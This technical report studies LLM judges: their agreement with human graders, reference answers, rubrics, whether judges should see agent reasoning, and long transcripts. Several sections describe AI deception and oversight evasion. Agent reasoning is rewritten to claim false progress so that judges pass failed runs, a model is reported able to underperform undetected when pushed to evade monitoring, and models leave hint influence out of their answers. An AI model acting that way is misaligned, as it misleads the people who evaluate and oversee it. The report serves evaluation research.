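- *Self-coherence*: the user's last message contradicts something the assistant correctly said earlier, and the model must not simply agree.

Human raters graded replies from six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues compared these grades with those of two kinds of judge. One kind read the full conversation and general pass/fail criteria for the category, while the other read the final reply and the question written for the item. The team mainly used GPT-4o as the judge and reports reaching the same conclusion with Claude.

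| Category | Agreement with full history and category criteria | Agreement with the written question | Agreement from failing every reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction retention | 44.44% | 92.26% | 71% |
| Inference memory | 37.53% | 94.62% | 79% |
| Reliable versioned editing | 31.82% | 94.85% | 81% |
| Self-coherence | 31.05% | 94.12% | 75% |
| Overall | 37.33% | 93.95% | 77% |

The paper also reports the overall results as 36.01% and 93.91%, and elsewhere as 36% and 93%, but the differences are too small to matter here. The last column is derived from the paper's published human pass rates and does not appear in the paper itself.

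### Checking the two figures

That last column is high because the team kept only conversations on which at least three of the six models failed. Human raters passed about 23% of the replies, so a judge that failed every reply would agree with them about 77% of the time. The improvement from the written question is therefore the rise from 77% to 94%.

The calculations below are also not from the paper. They assume that its "alignment score" is the share of replies on which the judge and the humans gave the same verdict.

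The judge with the question passed about 23% of replies, as the humans did. Chance agreement is therefore 0.233² + 0.767² ≈ 0.64, and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for it, is

κ = (0.94 − 0.64) / (1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.83

This is strong agreement. The two kinds of error must be about equally common, since both sides passed the same share of replies. Of the 1,638 replies, the judge wrongly passed about 50, or 4% of those that should have failed, and wrongly failed about 50, or 13% of those that should have passed.

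The judge with the full history disagreed with the humans on 62.7% of replies. At most 23.3% can be good replies that it failed, because there were no more good replies than that. The rest must be failures that it passed:

62.7% − 23.3% = 39.4% of all replies

The judge agreed with the humans less often than a coin toss would have. Failures made up 76.7% of all replies, so the judge passed at least 39.4 / 76.7, or about half, of them. That minimum assumes it failed every good reply. If it instead passed every good reply, it must have passed 82% of the failures, and kappa would be about 0.09, the highest value these figures allow.

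Random error alone would not make a judge less accurate than a coin toss. The judge probably overlooked the allergy, as the tested model had, and so passed replies that would be fine only for someone without it.

### Two changes at once

Between the two set-ups, the judge lost the conversation and gained a question written for the item. The study therefore has results for only two of the four possible combinations:

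| | General criteria for the category | Question written for the item |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 37% | no result |
| Final reply only | no result | 94% |

The bottom-left result is easy to guess, since a judge with neither the conversation nor the question has no information about the allergy. The top-right result would show whether removing the conversation helped. If a judge with both the conversation and the question also reached 94%, the whole gain would come from the question, and removing the conversation would only save money.

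Later work suggests that this is at least possible. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models as judges. Each judge received one written requirement at a time, with either a complete research report or the complete run of a coding agent. The reports averaged 7,100 tokens and the coding runs 49,400. The best judge had a balanced accuracy of 94.7% on the reports and 89.4% on the coding runs, while human annotators had 94.5% and 90.5% against the same final labels. These judges answered specific questions well even when given far more text than a MultiChallenge conversation contains.

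Length is also unlikely to be the problem in MultiChallenge itself. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues saw no trend in the tested models' scores as the number of turns rose, and they suggest that the difficulty comes from the reasoning. A judge given the question no longer needs to do that reasoning, whether or not it also sees the conversation.

### When the judge makes the same mistake

The team's explanation is that the judges could not do the task themselves. No model passed more than half of the conversations, so there was little reason to trust one to grade the others. GPT-4o passed only 5% of the inference-memory items. The team also chose the conversations based on the failures of six models, including GPT-4o, so the benchmark favours items that this judge would get wrong. A judge that sees the full history would probably do better on ordinary conversations.

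Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, put the idea into a simple model. A judge with no reference answer privately works out its own answer and passes a response that matches it. Let c be the probability that the judge's own answer is right. Let ρ be the probability that, when the response is wrong, the judge has arrived at the same wrong answer. The judge's balanced accuracy is then

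½ (1 + c − ρ)

If a judge solves 40% of the items but repeats the tested model's mistake 50% of the time, its balanced accuracy is 45%, which is worse than the 50% expected from chance. This calculation is for tasks with one right answer and no rubric, so it applies only loosely to MultiChallenge.

Models have since improved, and the claim that no model can do even half of the task is out of date. On Scale Labs' *MultiChallenge* leaderboard, which uses a revised version of the benchmark, Muse Spark scores 75.5%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 71.4% and GPT-5.4 Pro 69.2%, and newer models have already come out. But a judge with a high average score can still miss every failure if it fails on the same conversations as the tested model. Suppose both solve the same 75 of 100 conversations and miss the crucial fact in the other 25. The judge then passes all 100 replies, so it agrees with humans 75% of the time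 but catches none of the failures.

Neither the leaderboard nor Scale's account of the revision includes a new test with the full history, so it is unclear how far a 2026 judge would share a 2026 model's mistakes on these conversations. There is some evidence from other tasks. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compared a judge's accuracy on requests where it could have improved a flawed response unaided with its accuracy on requests where it could not. The judge preferred the better of two responses 87.7% of the time on the first kind and 72.2% on the second, which is still much better than chance.

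Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to share mistakes with each other too. If k judges have an average correlation r between their errors, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1) r)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine judges, which makes them worth 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, where independent errors would have produced almost no such cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, put the value of ten judges at about 3.5 and found that the most accurate ones shared errors even more, including judges from different companies. A panel of such judges could easily agree that the almond biscuits look delicious.

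### Giving the judge a correct answer

When a question has one right answer, a reference answer can serve the same purpose as a written question. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested this without removing any context, so it separates two changes that MultiChallenge combined: removing the conversation and giving the judge something to check against. Financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full solutions, in two-turn conversations, and the team added 40 mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Experts then graded 1,200 responses from six models. Five of the models also served as judges and were given no reference, an answer they had written themselves, or a correct answer from a human.

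The table gives each judge's kappa with the experts when it graded one response at a time. It separates questions the judge had answered correctly as a test-taker from those it had answered wrongly.

| Judge | Answered correctly: no reference | Answered correctly: human reference | Answered wrongly: no reference | Answered wrongly: own reference | Answered wrongly: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
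| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

The judges were close to useless without a reference on questions they had answered wrongly, and writing their own reference brought little or no consistent improvement. A correct reference made them useful again. The judges are old, but the pattern matches the one suspected in MultiChallenge, and here the conversation was always in the prompt. A small judge such as Qwen 2.5 7B could also do better with human references than GPT-4o did without them.

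The reference has to be correct, but a human doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.61 with GPT-4o answers that people had checked, and 0.69 with human answers. It fell to 0.21 with subtly wrong references. References from unrelated questions did no harm overall, perhaps because they were obviously irrelevant.

GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's reference answers for mathematics and reasoning questions. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of the 40 were incorrect or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

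A judge's preferences can still affect its scores when the reference answer is incomplete. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a collection of human-written puzzles, first gave its judges fragments of solutions taken from spoilers. Using these fragments, Claude Opus 4.8 scored models of its own family 1.4 points higher than the other judges did. The difference disappeared when the judges were given clean reference answers.

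### When a reference gets in the way

A reference works less well when several responses would be acceptable, as the earlier experiment with news summaries showed. Sequences of tool calls are similar. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026) had models plan tool calls for 3,808 business requests. Six judges scored each plan on its choice of tools, parameters, order and coverage of the request, both with and without seeing a verified correct sequence. The team measured how closely the judges' scores matched those of a program that compared each plan with the correct sequence.

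The correct sequence helped judges such as QwQ-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, but lowered the match by 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues conclude that the stronger judges relied too heavily on the reference and penalised plans that would have worked in a different order. This can't be the full explanation, because the program also marks down any out-of-place call. The judges may have been harsher than the program. They could give only 0, 0.5 or 1 for order, while the program gives partial credit for each call in the right position.

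The team also gave Gemini the correct sequence for a different request. On medium and hard requests, Gemini agreed with the program as much as it did when given the right sequence. If it had been comparing plans with the wrong sequence, it should have marked nearly all of them as failures. Having a reference in the prompt seems to have changed its scoring regardless of what the reference contained.

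The averages hide a difference between easy and hard requests. Giving GPT-5.4 the correct sequence lowered its match on easy requests for all five models whose plans it graded, but raised it on hard requests for four of the five. This may be partly because the prompt without a reference told judges to give full marks by default, which is a good guess when most plans are correct. A reference seems to help more when failures are more common.

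Without a reference, all six judges scored between about 77% and 82% on hard requests for most of the models they graded. Pooling their verdicts gave 79.5%, no better than the best single judge, as would be expected if the judges tended to make the same errors.

### How well judges answer written questions

Audio MultiChallenge replaced the single question with several smaller ones, 1,712 in total for 452 conversations. The judges read the text of the spoken reply. Their agreement with human graders on individual questions ranged from a kappa of 0.765 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.873 for o4 Mini. GPT-5 Mini reached 0.870, so small models were evidently enough.

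A reply passes only if it meets every requirement, so a judge's mistakes on individual questions add up. Gosai and colleagues report 93% agreement with humans. If that holds for each question and the errors are independent, a judge gets all of an average conversation's four or so questions right only about 76% of the time. The overall verdict is right more often than that, since one correctly spotted failure is enough to fail a bad reply.

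Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) found much lower accuracy in *RUBRICEVAL* on questions chosen for their difficulty. Their judges read an instruction, a response and one requirement. On the hard subset, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did only slightly better than chance, with balanced accuracies of 56.0% and 55.7%. GPT-5.1 reached 72.3%, Gemini 3 Pro 83.0% and o3 84.8%.

Much of the contrast with MultiChallenge's 94% comes from how the team built the benchmark. Four judges graded each response against its full list of requirements, and the team discarded every requirement on which the judges agreed. The judges then graded the remaining requirements one at a time. Those they still disagreed on went to two stronger models, and the hard subset contains only cases where those two agreed. One of the two was o3, which gives o3 an advantage in the results. When people checked 160 labels from the whole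 benchmark, they agreed with 85% of them, so scores near that level are hard to interpret. MultiChallenge, by contrast, kept only questions that judges could answer. Scores on an ordinary set of questions should fall somewhere between the two.

Pan and colleagues also found that judges do better with one question per call. GPT-4.1's balanced accuracy was 82.2% with separate calls and 70.4% when it graded a whole checklist at once, and it wrote a rationale in both cases. Separate calls cost more, but judges seem to overlook individual items when given a checklist.

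Written questions do not make judges interchangeable either. In *ComplexIF* (2026), three judges read the same conversations and replies and answered the same yes/no questions, taking all of a task's questions in one call. The average pass rate was 68.1% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and 61.2% with GPT-5.5. Switching judges between two rounds of testing could therefore look like a change of about seven points in the models' performance.

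### What the question misses

A written question detects only the failures its author thought of. The nut question passes a reply that contains no recipes at all, and one that tells the user to serve raw chicken. Authors also tend to write about failures they have just seen. In Audio MultiChallenge, contributors talked to a model until it failed, then wrote questions about that failure. They had instructions to leave out general requirements unrelated to the skill under test. This measures the skill more cleanly, but a later model may fail in ways the questions don't cover.

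Long replies can also meet more requirements by including more material. Gosai and colleagues added questions about what a reply must leave out, such as any mention of leather products, yet longer replies still scored higher. They reviewed the highest-scoring models' replies and found no sign that length was the main cause. A few open-ended readings of complete conversations would help catch what the questions miss, and new questions could then cover those gaps.

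Sometimes the question itself is faulty. In February 2026, a year after the benchmark's release, Scale revised 54 of the 273 items, although two layers of reviewers had approved the originals. The team tightened questions and removed edge cases where several replies could plausibly count as correct (Gupta and Siegel, 2026, *MultiChallenge Update*). It also replaced the judge with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Gupta and Siegel credit with raising agreement with humans by more than five points, though they give no absolute figures. Such a rise from the original 94% would bring agreement to about 99%, so the comparison probably used different replies or grades.

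The new judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also shows how much the grading depends on the written questions. It scores 53.6% on the benchmark itself, according to Scale Labs, yet it grades models that score above 70%.

Having a model write the questions would save a lot of labour. Trained raters needed about 74 minutes to finish one MultiChallenge item from a machine-written draft, and 154 minutes from scratch. But a model that misses the allergy won't write a question about nuts. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a test in which carelessly generated rubrics lowered GPT-4o's accuracy as a judge from 55.6% with no rubric to 42.9%. *RubricBench* (2026) rated 17.9% of model-written criteria as least necessary, compared with 10.1% of those written by human experts. The models also often left out unstated requirements that the experts prioritised.

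A judge and a person may interpret even a sound question differently. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three judges with expert annotators. The judges agreed 89% to 98% of the time when the experts found that a response violated a criterion, but only 22% to 49% of the time when the experts found the criterion satisfied, perhaps because the judges were stricter about partial fulfilment. Questions about ingredients leave much less room for interpretation.

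Some failures are hard to reduce to a question that a judge can answer. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues left such items out of the public benchmark and are keeping them private until judges improve. They acknowledge this may limit the benchmark's difficulty. Leaving them out also raises the 94% agreement figure, which covers only questions the team believed judges could handle. Teams that need the harder items can send them to human graders and report how many there were.

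## Removing the model's reasoning

A judge of agents has to read at least some of the record of a run, because a written question can't replace it. The tool calls and results show what happened, while the reasoning is the agent's own account of it. If the refund agent looks up a second order before refunding the kettle, the lookup seems like a mistake unless the judge reads in the reasoning that the customer had bought two kettles and the agent needed to find the broken one. But the agent could also write "eligibility confirmed" without having run the check, and a judge that believes this will pass a bad run.

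One setting in Inspect Scout removes the model's reasoning from what the judge sees. The judge still sees the tool calls and results, so it can notice skipped steps that a judge given only the reply would miss.

### Rewriting the reasoning and nothing else

*Gaming the Judge* tests how far reasoning alone can change a judge's verdict. The researchers took 800 runs by web agents on tasks such as booking and shopping, and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the reasoning at each step. They left the actions and screenshots unchanged, so a failed run was still a failure. Nine judges then read the task, the actions, the screenshots and either the original or the rewritten reasoning.

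Two kinds of rewriting changed only the style, making the agent sound more confident or more careful. The other three changed the content, so that the agent claimed progress it had not made, blamed website faults that never occurred, or reinterpreted the task to suit what it had done.

In one run, the user wanted a hot-spring package in Beppu, Japan, from 30 March to 2 April 2025, but the agent clicked on 31 March. In its original reasoning, the agent wrote only that it needed to select 30 March, and the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed the run because of the wrong date. The reasoning was then rewritten to state that the agent had "successfully selected March 30, 2025" and that the system had confirmed it. The judge passed this version, although its prompt still included the click on 31 March.

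This report calls the paper's "false positives" missed failures. False claims of progress raised the missed-failure rate by 20 to 30 percentage points for GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V, while confident wording alone raised it by 5 to 10 points. Careful-sounding reasoning had the smallest effect. Stronger judges were less affected, as the table shows for four of the nine. The last column shows results with a prompt that told judges to rely on the actions and screenshots and not to trust the agent's thoughts blindly.

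| Judge | Missed failures, original reasoning | False alarms, original reasoning | Rise in missed failures with fabricated progress | The same rise after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 6.4% | 19.8% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.6% | 15.9% | 7.5 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 29.2% | 8.4% | 27 points | 18 points |
| Pixtral 12B | 41.9% | 9.3% | 36 points | 32 points |

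Difficulty interpreting the screenshots explains only part of this. When the researchers replaced the screenshots with written captions, fabricated progress still raised GPT-4o's rate of missed failures by 17.5 points.

A smaller test used live agents. Two agents based on GPT-5 mini attempted 50 tasks, one told to report problems plainly and the other told to sound confident and play problems down. They succeeded about equally often, but GPT-4o's estimate of the confident agent's success rate was 22.9 points too high.

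These experiments show what misleading reasoning can do, but not how often agents produce it unprompted. The judges also date from 2024 and 2025. GPT-5 labeled whether 500 of the 800 runs succeeded. It matched a human annotator perfectly on a sample of 50 tasks, but two other models' scores on that sample imply that at most four of the 50 were successes. The labels for successful runs, which determine the false-alarm rates, have therefore had little human checking.

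### Warnings, rubrics and repeated sampling

The warning is easy to add and helped every judge in the table, though it helped Pixtral only slightly. WebJudge, a rubric method in which the judge first lists the key points that the agent had to complete, also helped some judges, but less consistently.

Repeated sampling helped less against fabricated progress. With a majority vote over 4 verdicts per run, the fabrication raised GPT-4o's missed failures by nearly 93%. With 32 verdicts, the increase was about 84%. These must be relative increases, since adding 93 percentage points to a rate of 29% would exceed 100%. Voting removes random errors, but a false claim that misleads a judge once will usually mislead it again. Longer reasoning worked better. Raising Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens cut the increase from about 36% to 22%.

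A stricter approach lets the agent make claims but ranks them below other evidence. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft system that does this. It scores a run from the actions alone, then again with the relevant screenshots, which take precedence over anything the agent says. A difference between the two scores can expose an unsupported claim. The system missed 1% to 8% of failures, while one older judge missed at least 45% and another at least 22%. But the Microsoft system also used a newer model and more careful rubrics, and the rubrics alone accounted for about half of the gain in kappa, so the effect of ranking the evidence is unknown.

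### What removing genuine reasoning costs

One way to stop reasoning from misleading the judge is to remove it. When *Gaming the Judge* did this on the original, unmanipulated runs, most judges recognised fewer of the successful ones, with a drop of about 13 points for o4-mini. The paper calls this a loss of recall, which in this report's terms is a rise in false alarms. The paper suggests that judges misread some actions without the reasoning that explained them.

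They also found that the judges that best resisted manipulation recognised the fewest real successes. They conclude that the remedies mostly make judges stricter and do little to help them tell real progress from fake. If so, a designer could get the same result by telling the judge to fail more runs.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates these two effects. It assumes that each run gives the judge some amount of evidence of failure. The amounts form one bell curve for failed runs and another for sound runs, and the judge flags any run above some cut-off. Strictness is where the cut-off lies. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the curves:

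d′ = z(failure recall) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A stricter judge has higher failure recall and a higher false-alarm rate, but the same d′.

The published figures allow a rough check for o4-mini. With the reasoning, it caught 93.6% of failures and had a false alarm rate of 19.8%, so d′ was about 2.4. Without the reasoning, the false alarm rate rose to about 33%. The paper reports little change in precision, the share of passed runs that had really succeeded. If precision stayed exactly the same, o4-mini caught about 94.6% of failures and d′ fell to about 2.1. If it had only become stricter, with d′ unchanged, it would have caught about 97%. Removing the reasoning therefore seems to have deprived o4-mini of some useful information as well as making it stricter.

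A better test is to compare the two views at several cut-offs. Many judges return only a verdict, but a designer can ask for a score and choose the cut-off, as Chen and colleagues did in their study of overstated scientific claims. In this invented example, the judge scores each run from 0 to 10 for how likely it is to have failed:

| Flag the run if it scores at least | Failure recall and false alarms with reasoning | Failure recall and false alarms without reasoning |
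|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% and 4% | 70% and 10% |
| 6 | 70% and 10% | 85% and 22% |
| 4 | 85% and 22% | 94% and 40% |

Removing the reasoning changed only the judge's strictness. At a cut-off of 6, failure recall is 70% with the reasoning and 85% without it, but lowering the cut-off to 4 for the judge with the reasoning gives exactly the same error rates as removing it. The reasoning would have been useful evidence if the judge that saw it had caught more failures than the other judge at the same false-alarm rate.

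A single summary of the whole curve isn't enough to choose a cut-off. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) points out that two models can have the same area under the curve but differ greatly in strictness, and so need different fixes.

### Reasoning can make a judge stricter or more lenient

In other experiments, showing judges the reasoning also changed how strict they were, but the direction varied. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges grade Qwen3-8B's answers to 500 factual questions with and without the reasoning behind them. Only 23% of the answers were correct. The paper reports its figures as shares of all answers, and the table converts them into the two error rates used here.

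| Judge | Missed failures without reasoning | Missed failures with reasoning | False alarms without reasoning | False alarms with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The small judge accepted almost anything that came with reasoning, while Claude and DeepSeek accepted far fewer answers when they saw the reasoning. Tu and colleagues think the stronger judges can partly use reasoning as evidence, since Claude's agreement with the correct labels rose from 75.8% to 84.0%. But 77% of the answers were wrong, so a judge could raise its agreement just by rejecting more answers. Claude's balanced accuracy fell from about 81% to 74%, while DeepSeek's rose from about 73% to 76%. The set had only 116 correct answers, so neither change is measured very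 precisely.

The strong judges also reacted to content unrelated to the answer. Inserting true but irrelevant facts at the start of the reasoning, such as how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun, lowered GPT-4o's pass rate from 48.6% to 18.4%, even though the answers stayed the same.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 judges on answers to questions about images, with and without the reasoning that the model had written alongside each answer. Most judges were more lenient when they saw the reasoning. On average, missed failures rose by 13.8 points and false alarms fell by 11.6 points. Average d′, which measures how well judges tell good answers from bad ones, showed no clear change, so the reasoning mainly affected strictness. Accuracy fell by less than two points, so anyone tracking only accuracy would have overlooked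 the extra missed failures.

The judges became more lenient only when the explanation fit the answer. Generic filler made them slightly stricter, and reasoning from a different question raised false alarms by 30.7 points. Two of the newer judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not become more lenient on the main set of questions, though Luna did on a second dataset.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite effect from added text. Five judges checked restaurant recommendations against customers' requirements, using reviews that exposed every planted error. The team varied the account of how the assistant had supposedly checked its work, from no account to a detailed walkthrough with false claims of verification. The judges caught at least 99% of the errors at every level of detail. But the most affected judge rejected 58% of correct recommendations with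 no account and 96% with the most detailed one. Two Claude Opus models barely changed.

In about 60% of the false alarms, the judges said they had trouble telling which restaurant a review described. Labelling the reviews stopped that complaint, but the affected judges still rejected some correct recommendations. They seem to have treated each claim to have checked something as another claim that needed proof. The accounts of reasoning came from templates, so real reasoning may have a different effect.

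Some of this disagreement may arise because judges differed in whether they could check the reasoning. The restaurant judges were given the decisive review, while a judge of factual answers often had only its own memory. But Claude became stricter on the factual questions too, so the choice of judge also matters. A designer can't assume that removing the reasoning will make a new judge stricter.

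### When the judge reads other agents' opinions

In a multi-agent system, the judge may also see what the other agents said before one agent gave the final answer. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (Guerra, Qu and Hu, 2026) tested whether this extra context changes the rating of an identical answer. An agent answered a question, read the views of six named people, and answered again. The six were all right, all wrong, or split, depending on the trial. Judges then rated the second answer from 1 to 5, once without the six views and once with them.

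Other people's views changed the agent's answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, average support for the chosen wrong answer rose from 14.2% without them to 32.6% after six wrong ones. The views also changed the ratings of answers that stayed the same, but the direction varied by model. Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when all six people were right and lower ratings when all six were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the reverse, while Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed.

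If a team shows its judge the discussion, it can't tell whether a lower score reflects a worse answer or the judge's reaction to the other agents. Averaging several judges' scores could hide the problem, because their shifts may cancel out. Guerra and colleagues suggest having the judge rate the answer alone first, then report whether the discussion changes its rating. Their discussions were simulated, and real ones may contain arguments that help a judge more than six bare opinions do.

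### When the reasoning is the evidence

The judges discussed so far check whether an answer was right or a task was done. A model's reasoning is weak evidence of that, since the model can be mistaken about its own success, but it is much better evidence of why the model acted as it did. If a judge has to determine whether a model failed a test on purpose, the reasoning may contain the only evidence.

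OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that monitors, which are judges that look for misbehaviour, did better when they read the model's reasoning than when they read only its actions. Weak monitors also gained more from extra thinking time when they had the reasoning. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) found the same advantage with two small open models. For the larger model, the actions alone were enough on a task about legal judgements, where monitors that saw only actions scored 96%, but not on health and safety tasks, where they scored about 4%.

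Many models mention an influence in their reasoning but leave it out of their answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open models misleading hints. A monitor that read only the answers would have missed 55.4% of the cases in which a model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had influenced the model, the model didn't mention it in either its reasoning or its answer.

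A judge that sees the model's reasoning may still miss what caused its behaviour. In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), monitors did well when an explicit instruction had changed a model's behaviour. When the same influence was implicit, detection fell by 41 to 46 points in two of four settings.

Newer models may also reveal less in their reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected. A judge should not treat clean reasoning from such a model as proof of good intentions.

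If a judge's verdict sets the reward in training, there is a reason to withhold the model's reasoning even when it helps the judge. The model can get a higher reward by writing reasoning that the judge likes, and may learn to leave out the thoughts that a monitor needs. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that OpenAI accidentally let graders read the reasoning in some training runs for recent models, and that Anthropic had made the same mistake. A team can avoid rewarding the model for pleasing reasoning by using one judge that doesn't see the reasoning to set rewards, and another that does to look for misbehaviour.

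### Comparing the two views on the same runs

The results differ so much between judges that a designer needs to test the judge they plan to use. The comparison is cheap, because a person has to read only a fraction of the runs:

1. Choose runs from the real task, with enough failures to measure missed failures as well as false alarms. Check whether the logs contain the full reasoning or only summaries.
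2. Grade every run with and without the reasoning, using the same judge, question and settings. Remove nothing else.
3. Repeat both passes. If 20 of 200 verdicts change between two identical passes, a similar number of changes between the views means little.
4. Give a person the runs whose verdict depends on the view. They should decide from the actions, the results and, where possible, the final state of the system before they read the reasoning or either verdict.
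5. Count the errors that each view adds and removes.

Suppose the verdict changes on 30 of 200 runs, and the person sorts them as follows:

| | Really failed | Really sound |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged only with reasoning | 3 | 2 |
| Flagged only without reasoning | 6 | 19 |

Without the reasoning, the judge catches three more failures overall but raises 17 more false alarms. The person can make this comparison without reading the other 170 runs, because both views are right or wrong together on those. They would need to read a sample of those runs to estimate either view's total error rate. If the trade seems worthwhile, the designer should compare the views at several cut-offs, since a stricter cut-off with the reasoning included might catch the same three failures with fewer false alarms.

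The person should also note why each verdict changed. If the judge flagged sound runs because it couldn't see the purpose of a step, it needs the reasoning or a question that explains the step. If the judge passed failed runs because it accepted a false claim, the designer can remove the reasoning or require the judge to cite a tool result for every claim it accepts. The test is worth repeating when the model under test changes. Tu and colleagues found that even the judges that became stricter when shown Qwen3-8B's reasoning passed more answers when shown DeepSeek-V3.1's.

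## Shortening transcripts that are too long

A judge that reads the rules, the reasoning and every tool result can end up with more text than it can handle. Length can spoil a verdict in three ways:

- The transcript exceeds the judge's context window, and no verdict comes back.
- The transcript fits, but the judge overlooks part of it.
- The evaluation software, or harness, cuts the transcript to size without telling anyone, and the judge grades what is left as if it were the whole run.

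An outright rejection is easy to notice, but the verdict looks ordinary when the judge overlooks something or when part of the transcript is silently cut. Shorter input may help with oversights, but a judge that received a cut transcript needs the missing part restored.

### Transcripts that exceed the window

Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, tested decision models, cheap judges that return a probability without writing any text. In one test, they had to choose the better of two responses to inputs of about 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The service hosting one of them, Clef-flash, rejected 72 of the 243 items as too long, and Subramanian counted these as errors. Another, d1-ultra, has a 32,000-token window and scored 45.9% over all the items but 73.8% on those it answered. The lower figure makes it look worse than a coin toss, but the higher one overstates its accuracy because the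 items it answered were mostly the shorter ones.

Adding useful context can push a prompt over the limit. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) had judges grade research reports, scientific surveys, stories and other outputs averaging 9,250 tokens. Some prompts overflowed, especially those that combined a long output with a reference and a rubric. They counted every overflow as a wrong verdict, so their scores for judges with references combine the benefit of a reference when the prompt fit with the wrong verdicts recorded when the reference made the prompt too long.

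Agent runs can be far longer than this. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), experts marked 841 errors in 148 records of agents answering research questions or fixing software bugs. By GPT-4.1's token count, the research records averaged 287,000 tokens and the software records 617,000, and the longest had 7.5 million. Three of the eight judges tested, o1, o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, could not process the software set. The best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18% on the research records and 5% on the software records for identifying both the type and location of errors. Those models are long out of date, but the longest record is more than seven times the length of GPT-4.1's 1-million-token window.

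### Text that fits but gets overlooked

The cleanest evidence that judges overlook things in longer texts comes from translation. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models to mark every error in a set of translations. They presented the same translations in pieces averaging 103 tokens, as documents of 507 tokens, and in groups of five documents totalling 2,713 tokens. The human annotations also stayed the same, so only the grouping varied. The judges marked significantly fewer errors when they read more text at once, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku became worse at ranking the translation systems. Even the longest inputs used only a small part of these models' context windows, so a large window does not prevent this problem.

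One likely cause is that judges write answers that are too short. Claude's error lists averaged about 300 tokens when it graded a whole document at once, but totaled about 1,000 when it graded the same document in pieces. Domhan and Zhu point out that 99% of ordinary chat replies are shorter than 516 tokens, so a full list of errors is longer than nearly all of them. Showing the judges worked examples as long as the test documents barely helped.

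Keeping the whole document in the prompt and asking about one sentence at a time worked much better. The number of errors then stayed fairly stable as texts grew, and on long documents the marked passages matched the human annotations more closely. This takes more calls, but a provider that caches the shared part of the prompt can reduce the cost. The method cannot penalise a translator for leaving out a whole sentence, because the judge is asked only about sentences that are there. Similarly, a judge asked about each step of an agent's run would never be asked about the eligibility check that the model skipped, so that needs a separate question about the whole run.

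Newer judges vary widely in how well they handle long inputs. In Subramanian's test, GPT-5.6 scored about 81% from the shortest inputs to the longest. Kev-4B, a small decision model, scored 78% at 4,000 tokens and about 20 points lower at 8,000.

The effect of length also depends on the material. Chen and colleagues split each of six datasets into four equal groups by output length, then compared the accuracy of four judges across the groups. The judges had neither references nor rubrics. Accuracy generally fell with length for scientific surveys, long solutions to reasoning problems, and one of two sets of research reports. For the other set of reports, accuracy peaked in the second-shortest group. It did not fall for creative writing, where some judges did better on longer pieces. Medical reviews showed no consistent pattern.

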